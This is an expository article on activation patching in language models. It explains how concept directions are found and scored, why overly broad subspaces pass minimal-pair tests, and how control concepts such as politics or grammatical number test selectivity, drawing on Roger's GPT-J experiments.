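# Testing whether a concept direction is too broad: control concepts and selectivity in activation patching

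## Background: concept directions and the patching test

Activation patching is a method for studying how a neural network produces its outputs. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another input, lets the computation finish, and measures how much the output changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, call it a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers have used patching to find where models store facts and which components carry out a task. They also use it more narrowly to test whether one direction in the network's internal state encodes one concept, such as grammatical gender. A direction that passes this test may still encode other things as well. To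 find out, the researcher has to test it on control concepts, which it is not supposed to encode.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has 28 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers.

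The model keeps one running vector at each token position. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. One part of each layer, attention, moves information between token positions, and another part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

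An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token position. The residual stream is a convenient place to patch because it is a bottleneck. Information from the input can affect the output only if the residual stream carries it through every layer, at one token position or another (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024, *CausalGym*). Researchers can therefore look at any layer for a concept that the model uses.

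The natural unit for representing a concept is a direction in activation space, meaning a unit vector or the line it spans, rather than any one of the 4,096 numbers. A subspace extends this idea to several dimensions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers have known for decades that single neurons help represent several concepts at once. The individual coordinates of the residual stream also have no special status. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

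### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) expresses this by writing the activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present in the input. Early support came from word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman".

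Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples to the strong version include the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, and the numbers in addition problems, which lie on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong version as almost certainly false for transformer language models, but reports that directions approximate some concepts well. The weak version does not guarantee that any particular concept has a direction, so a researcher who claims to have found the gender direction has to show that gender is represented this way.

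Lee and colleagues add that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a stated model, location, concept and set of inputs. Their example is a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that used its activations to label each square of the board as black or white reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while classifiers that labeled the same squares as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. They also distinguish forming a representation from using it. A classifier that recovers gender from an activation shows that the model has formed a representation of gender, but later layers may not use it. Patching tests whether they do by changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output.

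### The claim under test

In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Fabien Roger, then at the organisation SaferAI, stated the claim about a direction precisely enough to test. Take a network N and cut it after layer L. Write N≤L for the part up to the cut, so that N≤L(x) is the activation for input x, and N>L for the part after it. For a direction d, split the activation into two pieces:

- c(x), the projection of the activation onto d, which holds only information about the target concept (the concept that d is claimed to encode);
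- rest(x), everything orthogonal to d, which holds only information unrelated to the target concept.

The network's output is then N(x) = N>L(c(x) + rest(x)). This equation holds for any direction, since the two pieces always add up to the full activation. The claim also requires that c(x) depend only on the concept, and rest(x) on everything except the concept. Roger notes that a patching experiment can check only a slightly weaker version of this claim, because information that the later layers never use doesn't affect the output.

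### One patch, step by step

In Roger's example for gender, the researcher takes a value from the run on the source input, "but her favorite color is", and patches it into the run on the base input, "but his favorite color is".

1. Run the model on the source input. Save the activation after layer L at every token position, and note the probability of "pink" as the next word.
2. Do the same for the base input.
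3. At every position, build a new activation from the source's c and the base's rest. Roger uses the same direction d at all positions.
4. Feed these combined activations into the remaining layers and read off the probability of "pink" again.

If the claim is true, the outcome of step 4 follows. The two sentences differ only in gender, so their rest pieces are equal, and the combined activation is identical to the one from the "her" sentence. The model must then give "pink" the same probability as after "her". If the later layers take no gender information from d, the probability stays the same as after "his". A successful patch thus supports the description of rest(x), but it does not show whether c(x) contains only the target concept.

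The patching test depends on the two sentences being a minimal pair, which means they differ in only one concept. Arora and colleagues generate such pairs from templates. For example, "The author near the senators" is followed by "is" and "The authors near the senators" by "are", with the distracting noun "senators" the same in both. If a pair also differs in some other way, the patch discards that difference along with everything else in the source, so even a perfect direction scores badly. For concepts that are hard to isolate in clean pairs, Roger therefore treats the score as a lower bound on how good the direction is.

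In practice the researcher does not have to compute the two pieces separately. The one-dimensional patch that Arora and colleagues use comes to

patched activation = b + (s·d − b·d) d

where b is the base activation, s is the source activation, and the dot product with d measures how far an activation extends along d. The formula moves b along d until it extends as far as s does and changes nothing else. An invented example in two dimensions: let d = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, −2) and s = (5, 0). Then b·d = −1 and s·d = 3, so the patch adds 4d and gives (3.4, 1.2). Its extent along d is now 3, as in the source, and its extent at right angles to d is still −2, as in the base. The vector d must have length one. With a vector twice as long the patch would overshoot fourfold, which is easy to overlook when d comes straight out of a classifier.

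To patch a subspace of several dimensions, the researcher rotates the source and base activations so that the subspace lines up with the first few coordinates, copies those coordinates from source to base, and rotates the base activation back.

Many papers call this operation an interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues prefer that name because other authors also use "activation patching" for different operations, such as setting activations to zero. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mention that one reason to copy values from a real input is that the model would actually produce them, unlike noise or an arbitrary constant.

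### Scoring the patch

The success rate measures how far a patch moves the output from the base input's value to the source input's value:

success rate = (patched − base) / (source − base)

In Roger's version, the three quantities are log probabilities of one chosen word. In an invented example, "pink" has a probability of 8% after "her", 2% after "his" and 4% after the patch. Going from 2% to 4% is one doubling and going from 2% to 8% is two, so the success rate on the log scale is 0.5. Raw probabilities would give (4 − 2) / (8 − 2), or about 0.33. Two published success rates are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same scale.

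Roger also clips the result to between 0 and 1. If the patch pushed "pink" up to 10%, past the source's own value, the result would still count as 1, and if it pushed the word down to 1%, the result would count as 0. Clipping keeps a few extreme pairs from dominating an average, but it also hides overshoot. The success rate covers only one word. To compare entire outputs, Roger uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the patched output and the source output give every word the same probability.

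Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network behaves as a simple hypothesised algorithm would under the same change. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the base input is "17+25=" and the source input is "30+47=". Adding 7 and 5 carries a one but adding 0 and 7 does not, so an algorithm that takes its carry digit from the source and everything else from the base answers 32 instead of 42. The researcher patches the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the carry. The patch counts as a success if the model then answers 32 and as a failure if it gives any other answer. On this task, the scores for Gemma-2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no carry variable or may represent it non-linearly.

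For a minimal pair such as "author" and "authors", the expected answer is the one for the source input, so the accuracy is the share of patches that change "is" to "are" or the reverse. A patch can raise the success rate without raising the accuracy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "are" has a probability of 90% on the source input and 10% on the base input, and that the patch brings it to 45% while "is" stays at 55%. The success rate is about 0.68, but the patch adds nothing to the accuracy because "is" remains the more probable answer.

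Accuracy is also meaningful only where the model gets the task right without patching. Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the unpatched model answers either the base or the source input incorrectly.

### How researchers find a direction

The patching test takes d as given. The usual ways of obtaining one are these:

- Difference of class means: average the activations for each class of input, for instance feminine and masculine sentences, and take the vector from one average to the other.
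- Linear probe: train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activation, and use its weights as the direction.
- Principal components: take the direction along which the activations vary most, without using any labels.
- Adversarial concept removal: look for the direction whose deletion leaves linear classifiers unable to separate the classes, as the method RLACE does.
- Gradient search on the patching score: keep the model's weights fixed and adjust d in small steps until patching along it reproduces the expected output.

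Roger proposed a method of the last kind, Causal Direction Extraction. It picks the d that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched output and the source output, taken in both directions and summed over many minimal pairs. He later noted that further experiments had made him less excited about it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the better-known method, distributed alignment search (DAS). Arora and colleagues use a one-dimensional form of DAS, which searches for the direction that makes the source's answer most probable after the patch. The general form learns a rotation of the activation space, so it can also find subspaces.

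Class means, probes, principal components and concept removal find directions from activations, without using the model's output. The directions they find can therefore capture information that the later layers ignore, and the patching test is an independent check on them. Causal Direction Extraction and DAS optimise the same quantity that the test measures, so a high score on the pairs used in the search is expected and proves little. The usual remedy is to score the direction on new pairs, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes for DAS. Roger went further and chose test sentences that looked quite unlike his training sentences. He fitted his gender directions on English phrases such as "She took", where the next word should be "her", and tested them on the favourite-color sentences and on French.

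## Why a direction that carries too much passes

A direction encodes a concept if it carries everything the later layers use about that concept and nothing else. Patching between the members of a minimal pair tests only whether the direction carries the target concept. Roger lists this as the second limitation of his method. A direction that carried all the information in the activation would score 100%, because the test does not penalize extra information.

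Later, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) named the two halves completeness (how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes other properties). *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on facts about cities, people and other entities, measures completeness with a Cause score and selectivity with an Iso score. Recent work such as *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) still reports the two separately.

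We can't infer much about how fully an intervention changes the target from how selective it is, or the reverse. Canby and colleagues point out that leaving the activation alone is perfectly selective but doesn't change the target at all. At the opposite extreme, a patch that replaces the whole activation changes the target but can also change everything else the activation encodes.

### Replacing the whole activation

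Let the direction grow into a subspace, and let the subspace grow until it fills the activation space. Then c, which comes from the source, is the entire activation, and rest, which comes from the base, is zero. The patched activation is therefore the source activation. The later layers receive exactly what they received in the source run, and they produce exactly the source output:

success rate = (source − base) / (source − base) = 1

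This holds for any layer, any concept and any pair of inputs of equal length that give different outputs, so the result gives no information about gender or any other concept. Changing the score doesn't help, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched and source outputs is zero, and every patch succeeds if success means giving the source's answer.

The proof is exact because Roger patches at every token position. With a patch at only one position, attention in later layers can still carry information about the base input from the other positions, and the success rate may fall below 1. Huang and colleagues patch only at the last token of an entity's name and include the full-vector patch as a baseline.

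Researchers wouldn't present an entire activation as the gender direction, but they do fit subspaces with tens or hundreds of dimensions. The score doesn't have to fall as dimensions are added, from one up to the entire activation.

### What a minimal pair hides

For a subspace of any size, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, write the patch as

patched activation = b + P(s − b)

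where b and s are again the base and source activations, and P is the projector onto the subspace, the matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest. Only the difference s − b enters the formula. If the two activations agree along some dimension of the subspace, that dimension adds nothing to the patch, whatever it encodes.

In an invented example, an activation has three coordinates, for gender, tense and formality. The base and source sentences differ only in gender, so their activations are (−1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 5). Patching only the gender coordinate gives (1, 3, 5), and so does patching gender and tense together, or all three. The patched activations are identical, so the outputs are too, however complicated the later layers are.

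Makelov and colleagues also note in an appendix that directions that stay roughly constant across the pair cancel out of the patch, so a researcher can add them to a subspace without affecting the result. They also fitted subspaces of different sizes in the language model GPT-2 Small, which had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives an object to the other. In the residual stream, a 100-dimensional subspace scored only slightly better than a single direction. A reader can't tell from the larger subspace's score alone what the other 99 dimensions carry.

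Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence about a model's internals usually narrows the possible explanations to a class whose members all fit the evidence equally well. In their example, testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. By the same reasoning, a gender direction and a subspace for both gender and tense score alike on a thousand gender pairs that hold tense fixed. Scoring on new pairs guards against overfitting, but it doesn't help here because the new pairs also hold tense fixed.

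Poorly matched pairs make the problem worse. If the source sentence differs from the base in tense as well as gender, and the researcher still compares the patched output with the source output, a subspace that carries both gender and tense scores higher than a direction that carries gender alone. A method that searches for the best-scoring subspace will therefore tend to include tense.

A pair that differs in several ways can expose extra content if the researcher knows what the output should be when only the target changes. In the earlier addition example, the patch should transfer only the carry digit and produce 32. A full-vector patch at every position makes the model answer 77, the source's own sum, which fails the test.

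### The algebra for a linear readout

When the later layers are linear, a short formula gives the success rate. Let the output score be w·h plus a constant, where h is the activation and w is the readout, a vector that records how strongly each coordinate affects the score. Write δ for the difference s − b. The source's score exceeds the base's by w·δ, and the patched score exceeds the base's by w·Pδ. Therefore

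success rate = (w·Pδ) / (w·δ)

For a single direction d of length one, this becomes

success rate = (w·d)(d·δ) / (w·δ)

The numerator is a product, so the patch works only if both factors are nonzero. The factor d·δ is nonzero if the two inputs have different values along d, and w·d is nonzero if moving along d affects the output. Makelov and colleagues give these as the two properties a direction needs for a patch to work.

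Under this formula, adding an orthogonal unit vector u to the subspace changes the success rate by (w·u)(u·δ) / (w·δ). If u carries tense and the pair differs only in gender, u·δ is zero, so the success rate stays the same even though the subspace now also carries tense.

An idealised model shows how much a subspace of a given size can carry. Suppose that every concept has its own axis, that the axes are at right angles to one another, and that there are exactly as many axes as dimensions. A minimal pair for concept i differs only along the axis eᵢ (a vector of length one), and the model reads the concept off the same axis. The success rate on concept i is then eᵢ·Peᵢ, the squared length of the part of eᵢ inside the subspace. Adding up these rates over all the axes gives the trace of P, which for a projector equals the number of dimensions k:

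sum of success rates over all concepts = k

The scores of a single direction therefore total 1. If it scores 1 on gender, it scores 0 on every other concept, so a perfect pass also shows that the direction carries no other concept. The scores of a ten-dimensional subspace total 10, so it can score 1 on gender and on nine other concepts. The full-vector patch in GPT-J has 4,096 dimensions and scores 1 on every concept. This is consistent with Roger's remark that the second limitation he describes is especially serious for methods that use several directions.

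The calculation is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are only nearly at right angles, which is called superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the resulting interference between features as the distortion that comes with greater capacity.

The total can exceed k when there are more concepts than dimensions. For example, three concept axes can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with the model reading each concept along its own axis. A direction exactly along one axis then scores 1 on that concept and 0.25 on each of the other two, for a total of 1.5. So a small score on another concept doesn't prove that the researcher chose the wrong direction.

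### Three ways for one direction to carry two concepts

Even a single direction can carry two concepts, and how the test responds depends on how the model stores them.

The simplest case is a direction that lies between two concept axes. Let the first coordinate be gender and the second be tense. Let d make an angle of 30 degrees with the gender axis, so d is about (0.87, 0.5). A gender pair differs by (1, 0). The patch adds 0.87 times d, or about (0.75, 0.43), so the success rate on gender is 0.75. A tense pair differs by (0, 1). The patch adds 0.5 times d, or about (0.43, 0.25), so the success rate on tense is 0.25. The two rates add up to 1, as they must in the idealised model.

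If the base and source answers are equally clear-cut, the answer changes once the success rate passes 0.5. Every gender patch then changes the answer and no tense patch does, so a researcher who counts changed answers would report 100% for gender and 0% for tense, even though the direction is 30 degrees off.

Makelov and colleagues report fractional changes alongside accuracy because several components of a model may share a function, so patching one of them may not be enough to change the answer.

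The tilted patch also moves the activation by 0.43 along the tense axis, even though both sentences have the same tense. The gender readout doesn't depend on that axis, so the shift doesn't change the gender score. For a tilt of angle α, the shift is sin α · cos α times the gender difference. It is largest at 45 degrees, where it is half the gender difference. Makelov and colleagues prove this in a different setting, where a tilted direction changes the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

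In the second case, the model writes two concepts along the same axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to compress several input features into fewer hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath exactly solved the smallest version, which has two features and one hidden dimension. When both features are important and often present, the best solution can give them nearly equal weights of about 0.71. The hidden value is then proportional to the sum of the features, and the network outputs their average as its reconstruction of each.

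For example, with feature values of 0.8 and 0.2, both outputs are 0.5. If the first feature rises to 1, both outputs become 0.6. Patching the hidden value from one input into the other reproduces this change, so the direction scores 1 on the first feature. By symmetry, it also scores 1 on the second. The two scores add up to 2 because both features share a single dimension. No choice of direction could avoid this, since the network itself has mixed the features.

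The third case is harder to notice, because the model can still tell the two concepts apart. Let g be 1 for feminine and 0 for masculine, let p be 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and let the model store both in one coordinate:

z = 2g + p

| Input | g | p | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| masculine singular | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| masculine plural | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| feminine singular | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| feminine plural | 1 | 1 | 3 |

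The later layers recover gender from whether z is at least 2, and number from whether z is odd. Patching z from a feminine plural source into a masculine plural base changes it from 1 to 3, so the gender changes, the number stays plural, and the success rate is 1. Patching from masculine plural into masculine singular changes z from 0 to 1, which changes the number and leaves the gender alone. The same direction therefore passes both the gender test and the number test perfectly.

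The problem appears only when the inputs differ in both gender and number. If the base is masculine plural (z = 1) and the source is feminine singular (z = 2), the patch sets z to 2. This changes the gender as intended, but it also changes the number from plural to singular.

The limit from the idealised model doesn't apply, because number alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 as z rises from 0 to 3, and no linear readout can follow that pattern. More generally, Roger says his method won't detect a concept "more information-dense than our own" if the model stores it in one dimension.

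An appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition* gives a general formula for such packing. Two quantities x and y between 0 and 1 fit into one number t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z, where Z is a whole number and the brackets mean rounding down. Setting Z to 2 and letting x and y be either 0 or 0.5 gives the values in the example above, divided by 4.

The paper gives several reasons why large models probably don't use such schemes widely. Most of a model's computation is linear, so it would have to unpack the values before using them. Packing and unpacking need very steep functions, which are hard to learn. They also need neurons, perhaps too many to justify the space saved.

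In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. The smallest ones, with 48 and 64 hidden dimensions, stored the tokens in the same dimensions at different orders of magnitude, much as a decimal number stores its digits. Any direction in their state therefore carries information about several tokens.

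When Csordás and colleagues searched for a separate linear subspace for each position, patches in these two networks were 0% accurate. Replacing a token at the scale for its position was 83% and 87% accurate. In the largest network, with 1,024 dimensions, the linear subspaces worked 100% of the time. These results show that training can produce such a code, but they don't establish that it is common, because recurrent networks on a copying task are very different from modern language models.

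The experiment also depended on how the base and source sequences were paired. They differed at other positions too, and a patch counted as correct only if those positions kept the base's tokens. If the sequences had differed at only one position, copying the entire state would have reproduced the source's output and passed.

### The missing condition

Once the value of the target concept is known, the part of the activation along the direction must give no more information about what the model will output. The patching test does not check this condition, and the packed coordinate breaks it. A feminine word has z = 2 or z = 3, depending on whether it is singular or plural. If both are equally common, z carries exactly one bit of extra information. Both words in a gender pair have the same grammatical number, so the extra bit never varies during the test.

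Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, turn this into a formal definition. They split the activation into a concept subspace and everything at right angles to it, and they set four conditions:

- Erasure: the part outside the subspace has no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: the part inside has all the information about the concept.
- Containment: the part inside has no information beyond the concept.
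- Stability: the part outside keeps all the other information.

Erasure and encapsulation express the claim that the subspace carries the whole concept. Containment and stability express the claim that it carries nothing else. The formula for containment is

I_q(X; H∥ | C) < ε

Here X is the next word, H∥ is the part of the activation inside the concept subspace, C is the concept value of the next word, and ε is a small tolerance. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the concept is verbal number, for instance, H∥ must not help predict which word comes next among words of the same number, such as singular verbs.

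The subscript q means that the two parts of the activation are drawn independently, so they usually come from different texts. Guerner and colleagues do this because concepts are correlated in ordinary text. In their example, a language uses "walk" 30% of the time, only in the plural, and "goes" 70% of the time, only in the singular. Knowing the verb is therefore enough to know its number. Even if the subspace is exactly right, the part of the activation outside it still contains all 0.88 bits of information about number. Drawing the two parts independently removes this correlation.

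Independent draws also connect the definition to patching, because combining H∥ from one text with the remainder from an unrelated text is a patch between a randomly chosen source and base. The containment condition therefore uses pairs that can differ in every respect, instead of minimal pairs, to test whether the patch transfers anything other than the target concept.

It can also miss effects, because it covers only the next word and averages over all base texts. An effect that raises a word's probability in some contexts and lowers it in others could cancel out.

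Guerner and colleagues measured containment for one-dimensional subspaces found with LEACE, a method for removing a concept from activations. They converted containment to a ratio, where 1 means the subspace carries no information beyond the concept. The average was 0.77 across verbal number in English, grammatical gender in French and four kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews. So a single direction carried, on average, 23% as much information about the next word, beyond the concept itself, as the whole activation did. They take this as a sign that the concepts are strongly correlated with other features.

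Their results also show that an intervention can succeed along a direction that carries much besides the concept. For verbal number in Llama 2, the containment ratio was 0.78, so the direction also carried a good deal of other information. Yet when they replaced the component along this direction with components from texts of the chosen number, the model picked the matching verb form nearly as often as it had picked the correct form without intervention. For French gender, the ratio was 0.93, the best of all, but the same intervention failed. That direction carried little besides gender, but only about a third of the gender information. Guerner and colleagues attribute the failure to the French model, which was smaller and had less training data.

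A direction's effects on the output have to be measured, because they can't be reliably inferred from the concepts it correlates with. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, then extracted features with sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a long list of mostly zero values. Most features tracked only one of the four concepts, but changing the feature that best matched a concept often affected several concepts in the output.

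In the linear formula, whether d varies with tense depends on d·δ for a tense pair, while the effect of moving along d on tense depends on w·d, where w is the tense readout. Either product can be zero when the other is not.

Containment is defined by the model's output, so in principle it covers such effects, but computing it exactly requires sums over every activation the model could produce. Guerner and colleagues estimated it from samples and considered it too computationally demanding to use as a target when searching for a subspace. Roger's substitute, which takes less computation, is to measure the direction's success rate on a few unrelated concepts. In the packed example, this would show that the gender direction is too broad, but only if the researcher included number among those concepts.

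## Choosing the control concepts

A control test can reveal extra content in a direction only if the researcher chose a control concept that is part of that content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines an intervention's specificity in terms of the target behavior and "a set of relevant control behaviours". The researcher decides which behaviors are relevant, and whether a direction looks precise or too broad can depend on that choice.

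Some controls score near zero for every direction, so passing them doesn't show that a direction is selective. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an extreme case from physics, where the test is whether a simplified description of a physical system can predict its own future. A description that maps every state to zero does this without error, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems although it retained nothing about them. Before patching along the direction under test, a researcher should check that each control scores well above zero for at least one other direction.

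### What makes a control usable

A researcher can use a control such as tense in two ways. They can patch along the gender direction between two sentences that differ only in tense, or patch between sentences that differ in gender and then ask the model something that depends on tense. The control must meet the same requirements in both cases.

The model's output has to change with the control concept even when nothing is patched. If GPT-J gave "red" the same probability after "Republican" as after "Democrat", the success rate would be undefined, because it divides by the difference between source and base. Dividing by a tiny difference would magnify any stray effect. A researcher who counts changed answers instead would record zero, because the source and base answers would be the same. Huang and colleagues therefore generally keep only the items that the model answers correctly without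 a patch. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, sets validity checks in advance, including a minimum number of correct answers without intervention. Runs that fail these checks count neither for nor against a claim.

The control information also has to be present where the researcher patches. If the two control inputs have the same activation at that layer and token, s − b is zero, and the patch changes nothing for any subspace. This can easily happen with an example in *Criterion I3 — Specificity*, part of an online checklist for interpretability claims. The example uses object number as the control for a subspace that supposedly encodes subject number, and the subspace would pass with an accuracy of 0.48 on subject number and 0.04 on object number. But models such as GPT-J process text from left to right, and an English object usually follows the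 verb. In "The author praises the senators", the model has to predict "praise" or "praises" before it reaches the object, so any subspace at that point would score near zero on object number. English verbs also don't agree with their objects, so a usable control needs an output that does depend on the object, such as "it" or "them" after "The author bought the books and read".

Word order is less of an obstacle in BERT, which reads the whole sentence at once. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) studied subject number in BERT by reflecting activations to the opposite side of a number subspace, to make the model conjugate the verb for the opposite number.

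A full-vector patch, which replaces the entire activation at the same site, shows whether the site carries the information without using the direction under test. If this patch barely changes the output, a low score for one direction is uninformative. When the patch covers every token position, as in Roger's experiments, the information is always present, so this check always gives a score of 1.

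The control must neither entail the target nor follow from it, because otherwise one of the two concepts would have no minimal pairs. Huang and colleagues give the example of a city's country, which determines its continent. Paris and Berlin are in different countries on the same continent, so they are a minimal pair for country. But two cities in the same country are also on the same continent, except in countries such as Russia and Turkey, so continent has almost no minimal pairs, whether it is the control or the target.

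A simple way to check this is to list the combinations of values. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), two concepts are causally separable if the output is well defined for every combination. Gender and number fail this check in English pronouns because "they" has no gender, so changing "he" to "they" changes both concepts. French pronouns cover all four combinations with "il", "elle", "ils" and "elles", as do English nouns such as "king", "queen", "kings" and "queens". *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which intervening on one concept must not affect the distribution of the other. The stricter definition matters for pairs such as a city's timezone and country. Huang and colleagues note that the timezone doesn't entail the country but often predicts it, so a model may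 adjust one when a patch changes the other.

Finally, the control prompts should match the target prompts in format, including the form of the answer. A direction may encode the answer the model is about to give instead of the concept, and a control with different answers may not reveal this. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, searched for a small subspace that supports judgments about whether an argument is valid. The models answered 1 for valid and 2 for invalid, so the subspace might have encoded only the choice between 1 and 2. Most of the forced-choice control tasks therefore used the same labels. Kean and Boix-Adsera also gave the models the same general-knowledge questions with two sets of labels, 1 and 2 or A and B. Without intervention, accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the two versions, so a large gap after the intervention would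 have suggested that the labels were responsible.

Kean and Boix-Adsera removed a two-dimensional subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B rather than patching it. This cut accuracy on the logic task to about chance and largely spared the control tasks. In the final layers, however, keeping only the logic subspace also preserved other tasks. They attribute this to an output channel that logic shares with those tasks. Controls in a very different format might not have revealed this shared channel.

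### Gender, politics and false facts in GPT-J

Fabien Roger added controls because his score did not penalize a direction for carrying extra information. He studied three concepts at five layers of GPT-J and tested directions on the other concepts as well as their own.

For gender, he wrote 5 training patterns and 11 test patterns, each with many ways of filling in the blanks. One of the harder tests begins "Arden loves to dance, but", and the model has to use a stereotype to choose between "she" and "he". The paired sentence has "fight" instead of "dance", so the two sentences differ in activity as well as implied gender. A direction that represented the activity could therefore also pass this test.

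The politics prompts had the form "A state which is Republican is said to be", with "Democrat" in the paired prompt and "red" and "blue" as the answers. Roger wrote a third as many politics prompts as gender prompts. For the third concept, he used the language model InstructGPT to generate obviously true and obviously false statements, for example that the capital of France is Paris or that it is London. Each prompt contained five true statements or five false ones, and GPT-J had to supply the last word of a sixth. The concept was whether the five statements were false, although Roger warns that the direction might have captured some pattern in the words of the false statements instead.

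Roger's search method, Causal Direction Extraction, worked well on gender. It worked to some extent on facts, with only minor side effects on the other concepts. The politics direction worked poorly even on politics, and patching along it had some side effects on the gender tests. He suggests that the training set was too small or too noisy, or that GPT-J has no clear direction for political side.

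The politics prompts alone couldn't have revealed the side effects on gender. These side effects show that the gender sentences differ along the politics direction and that moving along it affects gendered words, but they don't explain why. One possible reason is that the answers overlap, since the politics prompts end in "red" or "blue" and one gender test ends in "pink" or "blue". If so, the side effects should appear mostly on that test. Another is that political side and gender are correlated in GPT-J's training text.

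Roger also used the controls to compare his method, Causal Direction Extraction, with RLACE, an adversarial method for removing concepts. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) introduced RLACE and showed that deleting a single dimension was enough to suppress the gender information that linear classifiers can use. In Roger's comparison, RLACE was the only existing method that carried over from his simple training sentences to the harder ones and, to some extent, to French. Causal Direction Extraction did slightly better.

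For this comparison he deleted each direction from the activations, replacing the component along it with its median value, and measured how much of the difference between two outputs disappeared:

success = 1 − (difference after deletion) / (difference before deletion)

If deleting the gender direction reduces the difference in the log probability of "red" between the Republican and Democrat prompts from 2 to 1.5, the success on politics is 0.25. Success should be high for the target concept and low for a control. At layer 7, RLACE's gender direction scored a little higher on politics and facts than Roger's did, so deleting it did more damage to these unrelated concepts.

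In the comments under the post, Roger wrote that the difference at layer 7 might be a fluke. Repeated runs of RLACE had given different directions, and he hadn't been able to experiment with it much because each run usually took a few hours, compared with about 15 minutes for his own method. A small difference at one layer isn't enough to show which method is better when one of them varies between runs.

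Roger later added a note explaining that two experiments had made him lose confidence in Causal Direction Extraction. In the first, he made new pairs automatically by swapping pronouns and names in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The technique worked much less well on these pairs, while methods that delete the difference between class means still worked reasonably well. In the second, deleting the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on gender-bias benchmarks. Roger names *LEACE* (2023) among the better alternatives. That paper tested removal on short biographies, using a classifier that predicts a person's profession. Before removal, the gap between how well the classifier recognized women and men in a profession had a correlation of 0.867 with the share of women in it. Removing gender from BERT's activations lowered the correlation to 0.392.

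Roger's two later experiments showed that results from a few handwritten sentence patterns may not extend to ordinary text. Neither experiment concerned the controls, but the same limitation applies to control scores. A gender direction that has no effect on "A state which is Republican" may still affect political content in other text.

### Distant and near controls

Politics is a distant control for gender, since the two concepts have little in common. A near control is closely related to the target, as grammatical number is to gender. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, draw a similar distinction for steering, which changes a model's behavior by modifying its activations, usually by adding a vector. They use "general specificity" for whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, and "control specificity" for whether it preserves closely related properties.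 For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they list, eight included a check of fluency or general performance, but only two included a check of a closely related property, one of them only in part.

Distant controls detect very broad interventions. *Criterion I3 — Specificity* describes a hub, a component that so many computations pass through that damaging it disrupts almost any task. A subspace that fills most of the activation also fails a distant control, but a single direction passes almost automatically. In the idealised model with one axis per concept, a random direction in GPT-J scores 1/4,096 on any given concept on average, and a random 100-dimensional subspace scores only about 0.024. A near-zero score on politics is therefore weak evidence that a gender direction is precise.

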